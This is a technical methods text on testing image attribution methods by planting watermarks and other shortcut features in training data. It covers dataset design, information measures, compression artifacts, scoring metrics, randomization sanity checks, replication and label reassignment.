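All three sets contain the same 2,000 photographs, and the confounded and balanced sets also contain the same number of watermarks. To keep that number equal, the balanced set needs a prevalence of (a + b)/2 in both classes. If the prevalences in the confounded set are 20 and 0 percent, for example, the balanced set should have the watermark on 10 percent of each class, not 50. Otherwise the watermark appears more often in one model's training data than in the other's, and this may cause a difference between their attribution maps.

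Comparing the confounded model with the balanced one therefore isolates the effect of the association between watermark and label. Comparing the balanced model with the clean one shows the effect of including the watermark in training at all, since the clean model is exposed to it only in the test.

The two pictures in a test pair differ only in the watermark, so when a single model is given both, the watermark must cause any change in the prediction or the attribution map. Without pairs, the experimenter would have to compare different dogs with and without the watermark. The watermark does not predict the class in the test pairs, because every picture appears in both versions. The experimenter therefore also needs a test set with the confounded prevalences to measure how accurate the models are when the watermark does predict the class.

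### How much the watermark reveals about the class

Suppose that someone has to guess the class from the watermark alone. The best guess for a picture with the watermark is the class in which the watermark is more common, and for a picture without it the other class. Since each class makes up half of the pictures, a random picture has the watermark and belongs to the guessed class with probability max(a, b)/2. It lacks the watermark and belongs to the guessed class with probability (1 − min(a, b))/2. The best possible accuracy is the sum of the two:

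max(a, b)/2 + (1 − min(a, b))/2 = 1/2 + |a − b|/2

A second measure is mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the watermark reduces the uncertainty about the class. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about an event with probability p, the mutual information is

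I = h((a + b)/2) − (h(a) + h(b))/2

The first term is the uncertainty about whether a random picture has the watermark, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known.

| Prevalence in dogs / cats | Best accuracy from the watermark alone | Mutual information (bits) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 1.0 | 1 | perfect |
| 95/5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | soft |
| 80/20 | 0.8 | 0.28 | soft |
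| 20/0 | 0.6 | 0.11 | semi-perfect |
| 60/40 | 0.6 | 0.03 | soft |
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 0 | uninformative |

The names for the types come from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of research on shortcuts. A perfect shortcut occurs in every example of one class and in no other class. A semi-perfect shortcut also occurs in just one class, but in only some of its examples. A soft shortcut may occur in several classes.

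The best accuracy is the same at 20/0 and 60/40, but the mutual information is nearly four times as high at 20/0. At 20/0, a picture with the watermark always shows a dog, but only one picture in ten has it. Of the pictures without it, 44 percent show dogs. At 60/40, half of the pictures have the watermark, but neither its presence nor its absence makes the class certain. The accuracy formula does not capture this difference, so both prevalences are worth reporting.

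The same watermark is less useful when there are more classes. If it is on every picture of one class and on no others, a model that uses only the watermark can reach an accuracy of at most 2/K with K equally large classes. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses this arrangement, with a hospital tag on the X-rays of one age group. With five equally large groups, such a tag alone would allow an accuracy of 40 percent, compared with 20 percent by chance.

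In practice, a model can combine the watermark with the rest of the picture. Suppose the prevalences are 80 and 20 percent and that, judging by everything except the watermark, a picture is 30 percent likely to show a dog. The odds are then 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of how common the observation is among dogs to how common it is among cats:

- With the watermark: 0.43 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.71, which is a probability of 63 percent.
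- Without the watermark: 0.43 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.11, which is a probability of 10 percent.

The absence of the watermark changes the odds by the same factor as its presence only when a and b add up to 100 percent. Absence is then just as informative as presence, so Clark and colleagues expected that the watermark's location would score about as high in pictures without it as in pictures with it if attribution followed informativeness. At 20/0, the presence of the watermark is conclusive, but its absence lowers the odds by only a fifth.

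The calculation assumes that, within each class, the watermark is independent of everything else in the picture. Assigning the watermark at random ensures this for the original photographs, as long as the watermark does not hide anything in them.

By the same rule, an 80/20 watermark changes the best guess only for pictures whose probability of showing a dog would otherwise lie between 20 and 80 percent. If a picture is otherwise 95 percent likely to show a dog, the absence of the watermark lowers that only to 83 percent. If the animals are easy to recognise, the watermark will rarely change the ideal classifier's answer, even though the watermark alone would give 80 percent accuracy.

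### Choosing the feature

A local feature changes only part of the picture, so the experimenter can compare the attribution scores inside and outside its mask. Zhou and colleagues restrict their method to local alterations for this reason. They used five alterations on photographs of birds: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise and a watermark. Each could get into a dataset by accident during collection.

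Real shortcuts can also be global. Different scanners or cameras may produce pictures that are lighter or darker throughout, so a mask of the affected pixels would cover the whole picture. The experimenter then has to separate the feature from the rest of the picture in some other way. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues did this by separating the lightness of each pixel from its colour.

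A watermark in a fixed position is easiest to analyse, because a model can detect its absence by checking one place. If the watermark may appear anywhere, the model has to check the whole picture to detect its absence, and the informativeness standard no longer requires a high score for the empty place where the watermark might have been. With a fixed position, however, the result may depend on that part of the picture, such as the sky above the animals. Clark and colleagues ran both versions. Randomly flipping the training images, a common way to add variety, can turn one fixed position into two, so the experimenter should flip the photographs before adding the watermark or not at all.

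The watermark can be opaque or translucent. A translucent watermark over the animal leaves it partly visible and is a possible suppressor, so a high score for the watermark in the balanced model is harder to interpret.

A conspicuous watermark is also quick for the model to learn and easy for people to recognise in the attribution maps, but a method that responds mostly to edges and brightness will highlight it in every model. A faint feature reduces this problem, but the model may not learn it. The survey describes a similar trade-off among existing datasets, where shortcuts that people can easily see tend to be simple. One solution is to run the experiment twice, with a conspicuous and a faint feature at the same prevalences, as Adebayo and colleagues did with obvious tags and stripes and a much less obvious blur. The two features then carry the same amount of information about the label.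 If the conspicuous one scores higher, the cause must be either its appearance or a difference in how much the models rely on it, and researchers can test the second possibility without any attribution method.

### Selecting pictures that already have the feature

Researchers can choose pictures that already have a feature instead of adding it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train a model to tell blond from dark hair. Hair color was associated with the person's gender in these photographs. They left this association unchanged, but other researchers have strengthened it in the training set and removed it from the test set by choosing which photographs to include.

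Selection leaves no traces of editing and uses features that occur in real data, but it has serious disadvantages for testing attribution methods. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call each combination of a label and a feature a group, and the size of the smallest group limits how many examples a researcher can select. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs in CelebA show blond men, so a set with equal numbers in all four groups could contain at most 5,548 photographs, about 3 percent of the total. The balanced and confounded sets would also differ in which photographs they contain.

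A selected attribute is also correlated with others. The men and women in these photographs presumably differ in hairstyle, make-up and clothing. Nobody can remove "gender" from a face to make a test pair, and it is unclear which pixels a mask for it should contain.

Sagawa and colleagues created the Waterbirds dataset for the same paper by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and placing them on backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), which used the same data, 95 percent of each class has the matching background in the training set, while the validation and test sets split each class evenly between the two background types.

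This construction puts every bird on a new background, so signs of cutting and pasting appear in all the pictures and do not reveal which background is the unusual one. The dataset also includes an exact outline of each bird, which can serve as a mask. Adding outlines later is slow. For *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), an annotator needed more than four hours to mark the birds in 287 of these pictures, and only in coarse patches.

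The prevalences are less exact than they look because some backgrounds show both land and water. The classes are also unequal. The 56 waterbirds on land are about 5 percent of all waterbirds, so waterbirds make up roughly 23 percent of the 4,795 training pictures. Guessing from the background gives 95 percent accuracy, as in the table, but always guessing "landbird" already gives about 77 percent. The background therefore adds about 18 points, compared with 45 if the classes were equal.

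Adding a feature is usually better than selection for testing attribution methods, because only adding it lets the researcher compare the same picture with and without the feature. Selection is better for finding out whether a result also holds for features that nobody designed.

### Compression traces

Suppose the photographs are JPEG files, and a program opens, watermarks and saves only the ones that should get the watermark. The watermarked pictures have then been compressed twice and the others once. Compression affects the whole picture, so a model could recognise the watermarked ones from compression traces in a patch of grass. An attribution map that highlighted the grass would be right, but the experimenter would count it as wrong because the grass is outside the mask.

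Models do learn such traces. In GenImage, a dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images, the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are uncompressed. In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), researchers tested whether a detector had learned this difference. They first compressed generated images to see whether the detector would classify them as real, but the test was inconclusive because compression may also destroy traces left by the image generator. They therefore compressed real photographs from another source, which contain no generator traces. The detector recognised 80.4 percent of these as real when they were uncompressed, and 100 percent after strong compression.

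The effect can reverse a conclusion. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that one detector seemed to improve when all the images were heavily compressed, which is implausible for a method that looks for subtle traces. The cause was again the difference in format. Correcting for it changed the trend under compression but not the detectors' ranking.

The simplest check is to subtract the original picture from the watermarked one. The difference should be exactly zero outside the mask. This also reveals mistakes such as resizing the picture after adding the watermark, which smears the watermark's edges into neighbouring pixels.

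Someone who receives a finished dataset without the originals can't do this, but they can look for traces of the compression. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) shows that these blocks can leave a regular grid in the noise that remains after the image content is removed. The grid was clear in one collection of bedroom photographs, and image generators trained on that collection reproduced it. But it was barely visible in ImageNet. GenImage takes its real photographs from ImageNet, and the detector had learned to recognise their compression. A missing grid therefore doesn't prove that the data are free of compression traces.

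A more general check is to black out the watermark's place in every picture of the balanced set and train a new model to predict which pictures had the watermark. If the model does better than chance, either the editing left traces elsewhere or the draw was not random. This check works best when the watermark's position is fixed, since black patches in varying places could themselves differ between the two groups. As with other masked images, a failure to beat chance is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

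### Covered objects, leaks and older differences

An opaque watermark may hide part of the image that the model uses to recognise the animal. At 80/20, four times as many dogs as cats carry the watermark, so adding it may also change how recognisable the dogs are compared with the cats.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, measured the loss in accuracy in a dataset with large objects. They pasted animals and everyday items at random positions into photographs of places, such as bedrooms and cornfields, with each object scaled to between a third and a half of the size of the scene. All ten kinds of object appeared in all ten kinds of place. A model trained to recognise the places correctly classified 94.0 percent of test images with an object and 95.5 percent of those without one, although every training image contained an object. The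 hidden parts of the scene must therefore have been of some use. The loss is small considering the size of the objects, but it can be larger when the class depends on a small detail that the watermark covers.

To check whether the watermark covers part of the animal, the experimenter can run the balanced model on the test pairs. This model was trained on pictures with and without the watermark, and the watermark did not predict the class. If the model's accuracy is clearly lower with the watermark, the watermark probably hides or disturbs part of the animal. The clean model is less suitable for this check because it was trained without the watermark, so its accuracy may drop simply because the watermark is new. Where outlines of the animals are available, the experimenter can also measure directly how often they overlap with the mask.

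If every photograph keeps the number it had before the alteration, leaks between the splits are easy to find, because no number should occur in more than one split. Comparing the finished files would miss a picture that has the watermark in one split and lacks it in another. Near-duplicates, such as several photographs of the same dog taken seconds apart or several X-rays of the same patient, have different numbers, so the experimenter should group them before the split and keep each group in one split.

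The photographs may already contain the feature that the experimenter wants to plant, and it may be more common in one class than in the other. If 10 percent of the dog pictures come with a photographer's watermark and none of the cat pictures do, the "clean" set has prevalences of 10 and 0 percent, and a classifier can reach 55 percent accuracy from watermarks alone. Yang and Kim avoided this problem by removing all scenes that already contained one of their object classes. To find watermarks, the experimenter can look through a random sample of each class or search the pictures for text.

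The area where the watermark will go may also differ between the classes, for instance because more of the dogs are outdoors with sky above them. Clark and colleagues found small but statistically significant differences between cats and dogs in how much of the attribution fell on that area, even for the balanced and clean models. They found the same with the Laplace edge filter, so the pictures themselves must differ. Running such a filter on the clean pictures of each class reveals the problem before any training. If the classes differ, the experimenter should compare the same picture with and without the watermark, or the same picture in two models, rather than watermarked dogs with watermarked cats.

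## Choosing the score and the baselines

After preparing the photographs and before training any models, the experimenter should decide how to turn each attribution map into a number, what to compare that number with, and which results would count as a pass. Yang and Kim used three scores and found that the ranking of attribution methods changed with the score. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) reports that people can easily manipulate the outcome of a faithfulness test through its settings. An experimenter who picks the score after looking at the maps may therefore end up with the one that supports the conclusion they expected.

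Zhou and colleagues state the expected result of each experiment before giving the actual one. Clark and colleagues also list rival explanations for a high score on the watermark, and the pattern that each one predicts for test pictures with the watermark:

| If attribution mainly follows | Confounded model | Balanced model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | high | low | low |
| Suppression | high | slightly lower | low |
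| Novelty of the feature | low | low | high |
| Visual salience | high | high | high |

A researcher who tested only the confounded model and found a high score could rule out novelty but none of the other three explanations.

The plan should also specify how large a difference between models must be to count, and which test pictures to include. Yang and Kim average only over correctly classified pictures, so that the classifier's mistakes don't count against the attribution method. In a watermark experiment, this would remove the watermarked cats that the confounded model misclassifies as dogs, which are the pictures where the watermark matters most. It is safer to use the same pictures for every model, whether or not the model classifies them correctly.

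### Attribution share and relative importance

The attribution share is the fraction of the total absolute attribution that falls inside the planted region W. If sᵢ is the score of pixel i, then

share = Σ_{i in W} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) proposes essentially the same score under the name "relevance mass accuracy".

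A larger region gets a larger share of the attribution even if the map is meaningless. Relative importance corrects for this by dividing the share by the region's fraction of the image area. The watermark used by Clark and colleagues covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 × 128 image, or 12.1 percent. A relative importance of 2 means that the average watermark pixel gets twice as much attribution as the average pixel in the image. The watermark's share is then 2 × 12.1 = 24 percent, so three quarters of the attribution lies elsewhere. The maximum relative importance is 1/0.121 = 8.3, when all of the attribution is inside the watermark.

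In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, SHAP did best, with an average share of 69 percent on regions that covered an average of 40 percent of the image. This is a relative importance of about 1.7 out of a possible 2.5, which is lower than 2 but much closer to its maximum. We can put both results on one scale by calculating (share − area)/(1 − area), which measures how far the share has moved from the value for a uniform map towards 100 percent.

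| | Area | Share | Relative importance | Maximum | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark with relative importance 2 | 12.1% | 24% | 2.0 | 8.3 | 14% |
| SHAP in Zhou and colleagues | 40% | 69% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 48% |

We can't tell which method is better even from the last column, because the experiments had different correct answers. Zhou and colleagues made the labels random, so an accurate model could use only the planted feature, and the share should have been close to 100 percent. Clark and colleagues' models could also use the animals, so no particular share was correct.

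Both scores are easy to inflate. A method that puts all its attribution on a single watermark pixel gets a share of 100 percent, and an experimenter can raise the share by drawing a larger mask. The scores can also be too low, because faint attribution over a large area adds up. Suppose every watermark pixel scores 1 and every other pixel 0.1. Anyone looking at this map would easily see the watermark, but its share is only 58 percent.

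When a feature is supposed to be unimportant, Yang and Kim warn against reporting the unnormalized average score inside its region, because a map of zeros would look perfect. Attribution methods also produce scores on different scales, so their raw averages are not comparable.

### Precision, recall and similarity to an ideal map

Some methods only select features, and researchers often keep just the k highest-scoring pixels of a map. Precision is the fraction of the selected pixels that lie inside the planted region, and recall is the fraction of the region's pixels that were selected. Neither number means much alone, because selecting the whole image gives a recall of 100 percent and selecting a single pixel inside the region gives a precision of 100 percent. If k equals the number of pixels in the region, precision and recall are the same. Arras and colleagues call this score "relevance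 rank accuracy", and the brain lesion study also used it.

These scores use only the order of the pixels, so they can differ greatly from the attribution share, and reporting both helps reveal when either is misleading. If every watermark pixel scores 1.01 and every other pixel 1.00, precision and recall at k = 1,983 are perfect, but the share is 12.2 percent, almost the same as for a uniform map. If one watermark pixel has all the attribution, the share is 100 percent, but the other 1,982 selected pixels must be chosen from pixels tied at zero, and choosing them at random gives a precision of about 12 percent.

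Arras and colleagues criticise two other common scores. Intersection over union divides the overlap between the highlighted area and the object by their combined area. It gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object, although the model may use only part of it. The "pointing game" checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. A method that always points to the centre of the image does well on this test because photographers tend to put the object there.

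A different approach is to draw an ideal map, in which only the planted feature has any attribution, and measure how similar the real map looks. In their 2022 experiments with hospital tags, Adebayo and colleagues did this with the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares two images A and B in small windows and averages the results. For one window,

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

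where μ stands for the mean, σ² for the variance, σ_AB for the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical windows score 1.

A blank map can score well on SSIM because it matches the ideal map exactly, and scores 1, wherever the ideal map is empty. If the tag covers 1 percent of the image, a blank map may therefore score close to 1. Suppose that a method highlights the tag correctly but also has faint speckle everywhere else, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the usual value of C₂ = 0.0009, the second factor in the empty windows falls from 1 to 0.0009/0.0109, or about 0.08. The useless blank map therefore scores much higher than the map that highlights the tag.

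Researchers also disagree on how to interpret SSIM values. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high, because unrelated images score close to zero (less than 0.005 even for natural images). *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) instead uses a scale of human perception and counts two maps as similar only if their SSIM is at least 0.99.

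An ideal map is also justified only if the model relies on the planted feature alone. For photographs with real labels, attribution share or relative importance is the better main score, with precision at k as a check, where k is the region's size.

### Signs, colour channels and classes

The attribution share uses absolute values, so it ignores whether the watermark counts for or against a class. If the watermark is more common on dogs and the model relies on it, the watermark should get positive scores for "dog". A map with equally large negative scores has the same share, although it suggests that the watermark is evidence for "cat".

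Taking absolute values also counts noise as attribution. Normally distributed noise with a mean of zero cancels out in a sum, but its absolute values average about 0.8 standard deviations. A signed sum can also mislead, because it can hide real contributions, for example if the letters of the watermark have positive scores and the gaps between them have negative ones. The experimenter should therefore report both the share and the signed sum over the region. The signed sum is easy to interpret for Integrated Gradients, because the scores for the whole picture add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline.

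A colour picture has three scores per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. If these are 3, 0 and −3, averaging them gives 0, while averaging their absolute values gives 2. Clark and colleagues take absolute values first, which keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling. Either way, the average no longer shows which colour mattered, which is a problem when the planted feature is a tint but not when it is a grey watermark.

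Most classifiers have a separate output for each class, and an attribution map usually explains only one of them. Suppose the watermark raises the "dog" output by 1 and lowers the "cat" output by 3. A map for "dog" then captures only a quarter of the watermark's effect on the decision. With two classes, the experimenter can avoid this by explaining the difference between the two outputs. With more classes, Adebayo and colleagues recommend explaining the class the planted feature goes with, on pictures that contain it.

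Software often explains whichever class the model predicts, which is risky when comparing two models. For an image of a cat with a watermark, the confounded model may predict "dog" and the balanced model "cat", so their maps would differ partly because they explain different outputs. This mismatch may be hard to notice from the maps alone. Arras and colleagues point out that an ordinary image classifier detects all the important features in a picture and separates the classes only in its last layer, so maps for different classes often look very similar.

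### Baselines that use no model

A random map is the easiest baseline to beat. Its average share equals the region's area, its relative importance is 1, and its precision for the watermark above is 12.1 percent. Zhou and colleagues plot share against area, so the random map appears as a diagonal line.

The raw image is a harder baseline. Clark and colleagues treat the pixel values as an attribution map, in which a bright watermark scores above 1 simply because it is bright. This comparison matters most for gradient times input and for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline image, since both multiply gradients by pixel values.

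Their other baseline is the Laplace edge filter, which adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. In an even area where every pixel is 0.5, the result is 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. At the edge of a watermark, a pixel of 0.9 with three neighbours of 0.9 and one of 0.5 gives −0.4, or 0.4 as an absolute value, so the watermark's edges stand out.

An attribution method doesn't need a higher share than these baselines, since the correct share may well be lower. But the picture and the filter give exactly the same share for the confounded, balanced and clean models. If an attribution method also gives about the same share for all three, a high share on the watermark is no better evidence of a shortcut than the filter's.

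Clark and colleagues also separated brightness from edges by repeating the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. Inversion doesn't change the absolute output of the edge filter, but it gives the bright watermark low pixel values. If a method's score for the watermark drops after this change, the method is probably responding to pixel values rather than to edges.

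### The same network with random weights

The best-known baseline replaces the trained model with an untrained one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input, and compared the attribution map at each step with the original. If a method's maps hardly change after all the weights have been randomized, they can't be of much use for finding out what the model learned.

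Gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. When it used absolute values, the ranking of the pixels stayed similar and a bird was still recognisable in the map, but when it kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

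Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who developed Integrated Gradients, objected in *A Note about* to an earlier version of this work, the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. The tests used handwritten digits, in which nearly 80 percent of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these pixels a score of zero for any model. Two otherwise random maps that share this many zeros have a high rank correlation. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which is also what one gets by multiplying the picture by random numbers. They argue only that the test had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy, and they do not claim that it is trustworthy. The same problem is likely when experimenters plant a feature on a black background, as in many X-rays.

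Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute such failures to the task. If a picture contains only a digit, a random network may also respond to the digit, so its map will resemble a correct map of the trained network. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify each pair by only one of them. In their example maps, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided Backpropagation would therefore pass the comparison with a random network on this task. A task with a planted watermark has the same advantage, since the picture also contains an animal.

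Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make the most serious criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, where they show that noise gets the best results. If two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, and the second factor in the SSIM formula shrinks to C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to zero. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore pass. They also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the lake should score low both before and after the upper layers are randomized.

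Binder and several of his co-authors developed LRP, one of the methods that does badly on the randomisation test. Their evidence that LRP is better than its score implies comes from occlusion, a test that hides parts of the image and has its own problems. But their argument about noise is simple mathematics and holds regardless. They conclude that the randomisation test is unsuitable for ranking methods, which seems right. The noise argument also undermines the use of the test in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which treats low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

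In a watermark experiment, the random network is still useful as a minimum baseline. The experimenter should randomise all the layers, which avoids the problem with the lake, and compare the watermark's relative importance instead of the SSIM. A map of pure noise then gets no credit, because its relative importance is about 1 in both networks. If the watermark scores 2.0 in the confounded model and 1.9 in the random one, nearly all of the score comes from the picture and the network's architecture. A large gap is less informative, because the two networks differ in everything the trained one has learned, so the balanced model is a stricter comparison.

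### Replication and effect sizes

Test pictures that all go through one model are not independent replications, however many there are. Training starts from random weights, so one run may rely on the watermark more than another, and this affects every attribution map from that run.

Zhou and colleagues built a text dataset in which only some of the words "a" and "the" predicted the label. They used it to test attention weights, which a language model uses to combine information from different words. In the first model, attention was concentrated on the informative words. That result alone would have led to the wrong conclusion, because the pattern did not persist when they trained ten more models in the same way, all of them more than 97 percent accurate. Across the eleven models, the informative words received an average of 15.9 percent of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7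 percentage points.

The effect on the margin of error is easy to work out. Suppose relative importance has a standard deviation of s_m between models and s_p between pictures, and the experimenter runs the same N pictures through M models. The standard error of the mean is then roughly

√(s_m²/M + s_p²/N)

With s_m = 0.2, s_p = 0.5 and 1,440 pictures, treating the pictures as independent replications gives an error of 0.5/√1440 = 0.013. The true error with one model is 0.2, about fifteen times as large, and more pictures will not reduce it. With five models the true error is 0.09, so a difference of 0.1 between five confounded and five balanced models could easily be due to chance.

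The experimenter should therefore train several models on each training set, varying both the starting weights and the split of the photographs, and redrawing which photographs get the watermark. Clark and colleagues used five sets of starting weights and five splits, which makes 25 models per training set. The splits are not fully independent, because they come from the same 9,600 photographs. Each training set contains 70 percent of them, so any two share about 70 percent of their photographs. Testing whether the result holds beyond this collection requires a second collection of photographs.

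The simplest analysis is to average each model's scores over the pictures and treat each model as one data point. Confounded and balanced models with the same split and starting weights form natural pairs. For their statistical tests, Clark and colleagues instead used one split and averaged each picture's score over the five models, which left 1,440 scores per condition. Their p-values therefore describe how consistent the difference is across pictures, not how much it would vary if the models were retrained.

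With this many pictures, almost any consistent difference is statistically significant. A difference of a quarter of a standard deviation is enough for a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Clark and colleagues report p-values this small for the difference between the confounded and balanced models, although the choice of training set explained at most 3 percent of the variation in the watermark's score. They rightly base their conclusion on the 3 percent. An experimenter should report the difference in relative importance, a confidence interval based on the number of models, and each model's result, so that readers can see whether one unusual run is responsible for the difference.

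## Removing the original signal by reassigning labels

A model may ignore a planted feature that predicts the label perfectly. If every dog has a watermark and no cat does, a model can classify every picture correctly from the watermark, from the animal, or from both. If the watermark gets a low attribution score, the attribution method may have missed it, or the model may not be using it. Zhou and colleagues remove this ambiguity by changing some labels at random, so that a model can't predict them well from the animals.

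### A perfect shortcut that a model may ignore

An earlier experiment shows why the original signal must be removed. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed photographs of birds on a sky background and photographs of dogs on a bamboo forest background. They trained a convolutional network on these pictures and tested it on the backgrounds alone. It classified the backgrounds with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned to associate them with the classes. The researchers concluded that an ideal attribution map would assign all attribution to the background and none to the animal.

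But the same kind of network told birds from dogs with 94 percent accuracy without planted backgrounds, so the animals were nearly sufficient too. The model Zhou and colleagues trained on the planted data was highly accurate on the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, and both together. A model that can classify an image correctly without the bird may still use the bird when it is present, so a map that highlights the bird is not necessarily wrong.

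The scores in the 2020 experiment also depended heavily on the choice of ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index to compare fifteen attribution methods with two ideal maps. On the simple map described above, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while a squared version of SmoothGrad and a related method, VarGrad, scored less than 0.08. (SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of a picture.) The second map weighted the background by the attribution it received when there was no animal, and on this map the same two methods scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because the second map compares a method partly with its own output. An edge detector would also highlight much the same parts of a background with and without a bird.

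Zhou and colleagues object to Yang and Kim's pictures of objects pasted onto scenes for a similar reason. Yang and Kim expect an object to score higher when it is correlated with the type of scene, but a model that recognises the scenes perfectly can ignore the object however strong the correlation is.

One way to ensure that a model relies on the planted feature is to keep the real labels, test each model by removing the feature, and use only those that "verifiably rely" on it (Adebayo et al., 2022). Label reassignment instead makes it impossible for a model to become accurate without the feature.

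### The procedure for two classes

1. Keep each picture's label with probability r, and switch it to the other class otherwise.
2. Alter the picture according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every picture now labeled "dog".
3. Train a model on the altered pictures and new labels, and measure its accuracy on test pictures prepared in the same way.

A model that recognises every animal but ignores the watermark will be right whenever the label was kept, which is a proportion r of the time. If r is below 0.5, most labels are wrong, and the model can do better by learning to say "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats. Its accuracy is then 1 − r. The most that any model can expect to achieve without the watermark is therefore

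max(r, 1 − r)

Models that sometimes misidentify the animal fall short of this cap. If a model recognises the animal with probability q, its prediction matches the label when it recognises the animal and the label was kept, or when it misidentifies the animal and the label was switched, so its expected accuracy is qr + (1 − q)(1 − r). For q = 0.9 and r = 0.8, this is 74 percent, compared with a cap of 80. A model with 78 percent accuracy may therefore be using the watermark, but comparing its accuracy with the cap can't prove it.

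With more than two classes, the experimenter specifies a table of probabilities R, where R_ij is the chance that a picture of class i gets label j. The cap is the largest probability in the table. With three classes and completely random labels, it is one third.

In the earlier example of 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, with r = 0.8, on average 800 dogs keep the label "dog" and 200 cats receive it, and all of these pictures get the watermark. The watermark is therefore on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, as in the 80/20 confounded set, but the label now matches the watermark instead of the animal.

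| r | Watermark on dogs / cats | Best accuracy without the watermark | Best accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100/0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80/20 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50/50 | 50% | 100% |

The first row uses the design of the 2020 experiment, with a watermark instead of the backgrounds. The last row uses a balanced set of pictures, but the model has to learn which of them carry the watermark.

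The watermark must predict the new label better than the animal does, but it doesn't have to match the label perfectly. For example, r might be 0.8, with the watermark added to 80 percent of the pictures with the new label "dog" and 20 percent of those with the new label "cat". If the animal and watermark indicate the same class, a model makes the same prediction whichever it follows, and if they indicate different classes, both labels are equally likely. The best accuracy is therefore 80 percent with or without the watermark, so accuracy can't show that a model uses it. If r were 0.6, the best accuracy without the watermark would be 60 percent, and an accuracy close to 80 percent would be good evidence that the model uses it.

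The cap applies only to new pictures. A large network can memorise the random labels of its training pictures, so high training accuracy doesn't show whether it uses the watermark.

### Absence and the joint effective region

In this design, the model can recognise half of the test pictures only by the absence of a watermark. If the mask contained only the pixels changed in each picture, every possible map of an unmarked picture would count as wrong. The combined mask described earlier, which Zhou and colleagues call the joint effective region, avoids this. If φ_l(x) is the set of pixels that alteration l would change in picture x, the region is

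φ∪(x) = ∪_l φ_l(x)

The region counted as correct contains every pixel that at least one of the alterations would change, whether or not the picture received that alteration. Zhou and colleagues point out that Yang and Kim, like the 2020 experiment, often counted only the alteration for the class in question, and so may have rejected correct attributions.

This rule applies to both pictures and text. If every article in a positive review is "the" and every article in a negative one is "a", a model may recognise a negative review because "the" is missing. A correct attribution still highlights the articles.

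### Checking accuracy against chance

A model that ignores the watermark can exceed the cap by luck, if more test labels happen to match the animals than expected. With N test pictures and a cap of c, the probability that such a model gets at least k right is at most

Σ_{n = k}^{N} (N choose n) cⁿ (1 − c)^{N − n}

For r = 0.8 and 200 test pictures, the model would get 160 right on average if it recognised every animal.

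| Correct answers | Accuracy | Probability without the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 170 or more | 85% | 4.3% |
| 180 or more | 90% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 190 or more | 95% | about 1 in a billion |

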